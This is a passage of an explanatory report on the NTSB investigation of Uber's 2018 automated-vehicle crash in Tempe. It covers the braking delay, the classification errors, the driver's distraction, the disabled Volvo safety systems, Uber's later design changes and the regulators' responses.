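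Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. This worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard without warning is easy to hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether unneeded braking caused any of these. The investigators accepted that a brief delay could make technical sense.

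The third step is harder to defend. When Uber's system needed to brake harder than its 7 m/s² limit, it did not use even the braking it was allowed. Guardrails, by contrast, still passed along a 4 g command when the F-16 pilot asked for more than 4 g.

The steps also worked badly together. An emergency began only when capped braking could no longer prevent the collision, and one second later a car travelling at 45 mph would be 20 m closer. Capped braking could be enough by then only if the hazard had eased, for instance because the pedestrian had moved or the system had found a way round her. If the hazard was real and stayed in the car's path, and the driver did nothing, the system would always give an alert and slow the car gradually.

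### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg. It later began to slow for a planned right turn and hit her at 39 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her as an unknown object, which the system assumes is stationary |
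| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, expected to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
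| About 1 | The driver looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends, the alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | The driver brakes |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed, and with them the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It then treated her as stationary or, once her class had stayed the same for a moment, as moving along the next lane with the traffic.

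Even classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough, because the system's design did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The system could predict such a crossing only from her speed and direction, after tracking her consistently. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have planned for this limitation. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers trained for pedestrians who cross between junctions.

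These errors used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between the first detection and the impact, before the delay even began.

### What one second cost

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. It covered about 19 m during action suppression, which left 3 or 4 m for the alert and the slowdown.

Stopping from 43 mph within 22 m requires a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's cap but below what the car could achieve on that road. The table estimates the effect of braking as soon as the system recognised the emergency.

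| Response from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
| --- | --- |
| Action suppression, as happened | 39 mph |
| Braking within both of Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| The same cap, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | About 22 mph |
| The hardest braking the road allowed, at full strength immediately | The car stops about 1.5 m short |

All rows but the first are rough calculations from the recorded speeds. The last row could not be achieved in practice, because a brake lag of a tenth of a second would use up the 1.5 m. Without the delay, the car would therefore probably still have hit Herzberg, but more slowly, which would have improved her chance of surviving.

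The delay also postponed the alert by a second, but an alert at the start of the delay would still have come too late, because the driver would have had to brake fully within a tenth of a second to stop in time. About 19 minutes earlier, the driver took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. NASA's drone pilots needed four to five seconds to make their first input after an urgent warning.

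The alert probably had no effect. The driver had looked up about 0.8 seconds before it sounded. She began to steer 0.18 seconds after it, which is too soon for a response to a sound, so she was almost certainly reacting to what she saw.

Fortune (2018), summarising the NTSB's preliminary report, wrote that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the driver. The final report changes the time to 1.2 seconds and records an alert.

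A useful alert would have had to rely on weaker evidence, such as the repeated changes of classification between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. But if the system often reclassified objects, it would have alerted its driver often, and the driver might have learned to ignore the alerts, as the student drone pilots did. The NTSB does not report how common such changes were.

Waiting to avoid false alarms is less dangerous when the system itself acts afterward. Auto GCAS also delays its recovery until nearly the last moment, but then it pulls the aircraft up at 5 g. Uber's system waited until it was too late to stop and then relied on the driver to respond.

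### The driver, her supervisors and the disabled brakes

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the late alert, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

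According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This estimate is probably low, because it appears to assume that the car had to stop by the time of the actual impact, and stopping takes 2.1 seconds. A braking car travels only about half as far as it would in the same time at a steady speed, so a driver could have braked about a second later and still stopped short of her.

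The investigators describe the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. A system that performed well could therefore make the driver less dependable as a backup, and the design left the hardest cases to her.

Uber had done little to counter this. The NTSB lists the company's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of its drivers, and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributes all three to a poor safety culture. Until autumn 2017, a second employee had sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet for making notes, which removed someone who might have seen the hazard or noticed the phone. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors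 rarely watched the video, although the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking started at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

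The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could handle pedestrians. Volvo also had an interest in the result. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably have helped, and its warning would have sounded 2.3 seconds before Uber's alert.

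The NTSB also lists as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

### After the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each part of the design that had failed in Tempe:

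| At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
| --- | --- |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | No delay |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | Braking up to the cap to reduce the severity |
| Braking could build up by 5 m/s² per second | 20 m/s² per second |
| Volvo's warning and braking disabled | Both active, with Uber's radars on a different frequency |
| Past positions discarded when the class changed | Past positions kept |
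| Crossing between junctions not considered as a goal | Considered |
| One person in the car | Two people |
| Video of the driver rarely reviewed | A camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds |

Uber shortened the delay gradually before removing it, and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. This suggests that the delay may have been unnecessary, but the evidence is limited. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber made other changes at the same time. The tests were also run at low speed. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph, compared with 29 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the system can gather more evidence before it has to brake. False alarms might still have been a problem at the speed of the Tempe tests.

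Uber also reran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash without an emergency manoeuvre. The test favours the new software because its developers knew about the crash when they finished it. The result still suggests that better tracking would have helped more than a faster emergency response, because an earlier prediction leaves time for gentle braking.

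The NTSB directed its recommendations at how companies manage and supervise tests:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, should make developers submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and should evaluate them.
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the developer will manage crash risks and inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit.
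- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal safety management system.

None of these sets a maximum delay for emergency braking or a minimum warning time for a driver. A reviewer could still reject a plan like Uber's, but would have no standard to measure it against.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments compulsory. It argued that developers did not yet agree on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group, and that the recommendation to Uber was closed in April 2024. Pedestrians crossing midblock remain a concern, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists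 an open inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old who was doing so in Santa Monica in January 2026.
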